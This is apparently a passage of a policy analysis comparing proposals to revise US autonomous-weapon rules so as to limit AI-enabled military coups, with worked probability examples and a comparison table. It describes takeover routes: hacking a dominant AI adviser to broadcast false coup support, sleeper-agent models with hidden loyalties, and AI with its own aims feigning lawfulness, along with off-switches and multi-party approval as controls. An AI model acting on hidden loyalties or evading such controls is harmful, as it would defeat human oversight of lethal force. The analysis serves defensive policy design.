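Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026) summarised Bondar and Mande's CSIS paper on June 16, eleven days after the presidential memorandum. Bondar and Mande start from the directive's wording, which defines an autonomous weapon by its function and doesn't specify what kind of machine performs it. They argue that command software can also perform that function, and they expect it to do so soon with no person in the loop.

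They would therefore define an autonomous weapon system as "any agent" that, once active, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits inside a munition or runs as the software that commands one. They also point out that NSPM-11 requires AI systems themselves to be controllable, a requirement that a definition limited to munitions would not help meet.

The CSIS definition would settle a question the 2023 text leaves open, which is whether an AI program that picks targets and sends them to armed drones is itself an autonomous weapon. Under the CSIS definition it is, so it would need senior review unless an exemption applied. This is the paper's most useful change for addressing the risk of an AI acting on its own aims.

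Read literally, the definition still doesn't cover the theatre-wide targeting software, because a person approves each strike and that approval is a further intervention by a human operator. In Small Wars Journal's summary, software that assigns targets and sequences fires "is already selecting and engaging in the functional sense". But even if assigning a target counts as selecting it, the software can't engage the target until somebody approves.

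Officials could read the definition broadly enough to cover the targeting software. If the approval step is only a setting that an administrator can switch off, the software is arguably capable of engaging targets without a person. Bondar and Mande also write that their change would bring in any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That phrase plainly covers the targeting software but is much broader than the definition they propose, so whoever drafts the update would have to choose between the two.

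They want to get such software into service sooner and govern it better, and they do not discuss takeover. The CSIS paper recommends one command layer for the unmanned systems of every service, so that an Army surveillance drone could direct a Navy loitering munition that was closer to the target. The military would own the layer, test it in exercises and analyse its performance after each mission. Bondar and Mande compare it to the nuclear arsenal, which nobody would leave under a private company's control.

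This recommendation would probably create more leverage than the new definition would bring under review. It would end the fragmentation that now prevents someone who captures one network from commanding the others. Government ownership would take leverage from company executives but leave it with the officials who ran the layer.

### Tightening the existing terms

Noah Tan, in a July 2026 article for Just Security, would keep the definitions and make them more precise. He worries mainly about oversight. Congress, companies and the public can't supervise these weapons if they each mean something different by "autonomous", and he partly blames the same confusion for the slow progress of international talks. He asks the Pentagon to clarify how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be, and how to classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps by themselves.

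A clearer definition of "specific target group" would matter most for swarms. Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia, is a borderline case. According to Tan, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could continue after losing its radio link, pick out and rank targets with its own vision software, and detonate on impact. Such drones might count as autonomous under a strict reading of the term but would be semi-autonomous under a loose one.

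Tan doesn't propose a maximum group size. If the Pentagon set a limit of 20 vehicles, an operator attacking 500 vehicles with 500 drones would have to make 25 selections instead of one. The extra time might let somebody notice a mistake or a mutiny. But plotters wouldn't need to persuade any more people, because the same operator could make all 25 selections.

On AI agents, Tan writes that autonomy may come to lie more in a mesh of connected platforms than in any single weapon, which would make definitions that focus on the weapon harder to apply. But he doesn't assign the agents to a category. The targeting software might get a label under his proposal, but how much that helped would depend on the rules attached to the label.

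### Limiting what one person can command

*AI-enabled coups* is about human plotters, so its recommendations directly address how many people have to agree. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would design military command so that no individual controls enough AI systems to stage a coup. They suggest having junior officers each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general could move a large force only through them. Alternatively, a large group of weapons could act as one but obey only orders that several people had approved. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvers, and a court could perhaps veto unlawful orders.

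These designs would perform very differently in a coup. Suppose ten officers share responsibility for 500 drones, and each independently has a one-in-five chance of refusing to join. If each officer commands 50 drones, the plotters have an 11 percent chance of getting all 500, but on average they get 400, which may be enough. If all ten must approve every order, one refusal grounds the whole swarm, and the coup order fails 89 percent of the time.

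Unanimous approval has a drawback in war, because the swarm would also be grounded if a single officer were dead, out of contact or working for the enemy. Requiring approval from any three of the ten would fix that but remove nearly all the protection, since plotters could approach every officer and would find three willing ones more than 99.9 percent of the time. Even these figures overstate the protection, because plotters may have chosen the officers themselves, and officers who think a coup is winning tend to join it together.

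*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, which also published the coup paper, lists similar measures for autonomous weapons. They include a limit on the autonomous force that any one human can command, approval by several parties, and geofencing, which stops a weapon from working in places where its controllers have no legitimate reason to use it. The article cites South Korean commanders' refusal of orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024 as an example of the check that automation could remove.

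Of the proposals, a limit on what one person can command comes closest to regulating aggregate leverage, but careless wording could defeat it. Forethought uses the term "autonomous force", and the appendix to *AI-enabled coups* uses "fully autonomous weapon systems". If those terms were defined as in the directive, 500 drones attacking a formation that an operator had approved would be semi-autonomous and would not count towards the limit. The main text of *AI-enabled coups* avoids this problem by using the broader phrase "military AI systems". A workable limit would count every weapon that acts on one person's order, whatever its category.

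The right limit is also hard to determine. Davidson and his co-authors note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those troops could keep other forces from intervening. Fifty drones near the capital might therefore be more dangerous than a thousand in the Pacific. With a limit of fifty drones per commander, a force of 108,000 drones would need 2,160 commanders. That is far fewer people than one crew per drone would require, but many more than advocates of automation would like.

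A limit on weapons would not cover the targeting software, because it commands no weapons. Such software could still help a coup succeed, as in one of the coup paper's scenarios. Several companies supply AI advisers to a military, but one adviser is better than the rest, so most personnel use it. A few officers hack it and have it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already happened. They take the key government buildings without serious opposition from within the military.

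### Weapons that refuse, and forces with different models

Davidson and his co-authors also want military AI to act as a check by following the law and refusing orders to break it. More tentatively, they suggest that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens, which would leave human soldiers to respond to any domestic insurrection by people.

Refusal could work well for targeting software. A program that refused to put a parliament building on the target list would stop the attack before any unit received the target. But people in a coup usually dispute who holds lawful authority. *AI-enabled coups* acknowledges that nobody knows how an AI should interpret the law when the parties make conflicting claims, and that a committee with the power to settle such questions for every machine could use that power to take over.

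Copies of one model would also tend to make the same decision, so 500 drones would probably all accept a forged order or all reject it. An enemy who could make the model classify a lawful order as unlawful could ground the whole swarm. The coup paper recommends that many independent teams test the systems in a very wide range of scenarios before deployment, which should reduce this risk but not remove it.

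Refusal doesn't protect against an AI that has its own aims and only pretends to respect the law. For that case, the paper recommends a remote off-switch under human control, hard-coded so that it doesn't depend on what a neural network has learned. In September, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner also put hard-coded human control ahead of new definitions. Such a control protects well against a disobedient machine, but it protects against human plotters only if someone outside the plot can use it.

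Using different models for different forces would limit how many units someone could control through a hidden loyalty in one model. In the earlier example of a country with 100 equal military units, a coup needs 50 of them. If one AI project supplies the model for every unit, someone who corrupts that model gets all 100. If five projects supply 20 units each, corrupting one model gets the plotters only 20, and they still need 30 more. Davidson and his co-authors warn that hiring several manufacturers is not enough if they all build on the same project's AI. A common command layer like the one in the CSIS paper could also undo the benefit.

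According to Greenberg Traurig, the Pentagon seems to be fitting autonomous systems into the existing military services instead of replacing those structures. This might allow the services to buy from different AI suppliers, though no published plan requires them to.

### Reviewing command software as a class

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways make the proposal that best fits the targeting software. They object that Directive 3000.09 leaves out software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets and ranks courses of action. They argue that this omission rests on a mistaken assumption that such software preserves human judgment, when the system has already narrowed the options by the time a person decides.

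They would extend the directive to this software whether or not a person approves the strike. The Pentagon would name one accountable individual in the chain of command for each engagement that relied on the software. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. The system would keep readable records of its reasoning, and lawyers would review the system as a means or method of warfare.

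They are concerned with targeting mistakes and unintended escalation, but some of the failures they want to prevent could also aid a takeover. One is the "sleeper agent", a tampered model that behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, as a model with a secret loyalty does.

Review at every stage would restore some of the separate checks that Ekelhof found in NATO's older targeting process. If a force processed 500 targets a day through six stages, and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take 500 hours a day, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. A theatre headquarters could supply that many people, but doing so would cancel much of the reduction in staff that makes the software attractive. The reviewers would also need access to the original evidence as well as the program's summaries.

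Naming an accountable person helps after a mistake but would not deter plotters who expect to succeed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also don't address who may change the target list or how many units may depend on one program. Requiring a second person to approve changes to the list and to the thresholds behind it would address much of what they leave out.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways would have to change the scope clause in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which covers only weapon systems. Bondar and Mande avoid this change by calling the software a weapon.

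### The proposals applied to three cases

| Proposal | Ship's defence gun | Armed swarm | Theatre-wide targeting software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count command software as a weapon | Autonomous, as now | Autonomous if the control program selects the targets, whatever the number of drones | Missed while a person approves each strike |
| Tighten "specific target group" and place AI agents | No change | A clearer line, but still no count of drones | A category, with its rules still to be written |
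| Limit what one person can command | Little effect, since a crew has only one or a few guns | Stricter as the swarm grows, if semi-autonomous drones count | Missed, because it commands no weapons |
| Make systems refuse unlawful orders | Little effect on a short-range defence | Useful if lawful authority is clear, but all copies may err together | Could keep an unlawful target off the list |
| Use different models for different forces | Limits the spread of a bad update | Limits what one corrupt model controls | Helps only if units use different targeting programs |
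| Review command software as a class | No change | Covers software that recommends the swarm's targets | Covers it, with human checks at each stage |

No proposal in the table treats all three cases as their leverage would suggest. Combining a limit on command that counted every weapon with review of command software as a class would come closest, and would not change how the gun is treated.

### Breadth, speed and the right rulebook

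A rule that covers all command software may be too broad to administer. Bondar and Mande's widest phrase might cover even fuel-scheduling software, which can lead to destruction if it decides which squadron flies. If only a tenth of the Pentagon's 378 AI uses influenced targets, senior officials would have to review about 38 systems twice each, and again whenever an update took a system beyond what they had approved. With that many reviews, busy officials might start approving everything.

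This argument works well against the widest wording, but it may not apply to a narrower rule. The Pentagon could require senior review only for programs that can add, remove or rank targets for more than a set number of units. It would first have to find out how many units rely on each program, which it should do anyway.

Another objection is that dividing control slows a country's defence. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from the European think tank cep, argues that when only one side accepts ethical constraints on military AI, that side takes on the drawbacks without the humanitarian or deterrence benefits that would justify them. It proposes pairing such constraints with international commitments that each side can verify. Forethought's paper concedes that some safeguards may slow adoption, and that protecting democracy matters only if the democracy survives foreign competition.

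The cep argument is weaker against safeguards for the chain of command, because a country that makes its own forces harder to steal benefits whether or not its rivals do the same. The safeguards would still slow its forces, but it could limit the delay by requiring extra approval only for orders to a whole fleet and for changes to shared target lists. Crews defending a ship would not need that approval. Commanders would reasonably want an exception for emergencies, but plotters would quickly declare an emergency to use it, so somebody outside the chain of command would need the power to end the emergency.

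Defenders of the categories can also argue that protection against takeovers belongs in rules on command authority, where it already is for nuclear weapons. They are largely right. A general could transfer control of 500 drones from ten officers to one in an afternoon without changing the drones' hardware, software or category. Officials review a weapon before development and again before fielding, possibly years before such a transfer, and can't foresee every one.

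Weapons policy still matters because command rules depend on equipment that can enforce them. If two officers must approve a fleet-wide order, the control software has to reject an order approved by only one, and engineers need to build in that check before the drones enter service. A revised directive could require this feature in any system that controls many weapons, and command rules could specify when officers must use it.

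A president could rescind both the directive and the command rules. *AI-enabled coups* concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but Davidson and his co-authors expect that some potential plotters would attempt a coup only if they saw an easy opportunity. They also hoped that contracts would help, since a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. The "any lawful use" demand and NSPM-11's vendor clause have since made contracts a weaker safeguard in the United States.

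Legislation would be harder to undo, and Forethought recommends using the defence and intelligence bills that Congress must pass each year. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command offers another opportunity. According to the memo that Vincent obtained, officials were to confer with Congress about the command's proposed powers by December 31, 2026, and the Pentagon was to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027. At the commander's confirmation hearing, senators could ask how many armed drones one person would be able to direct.
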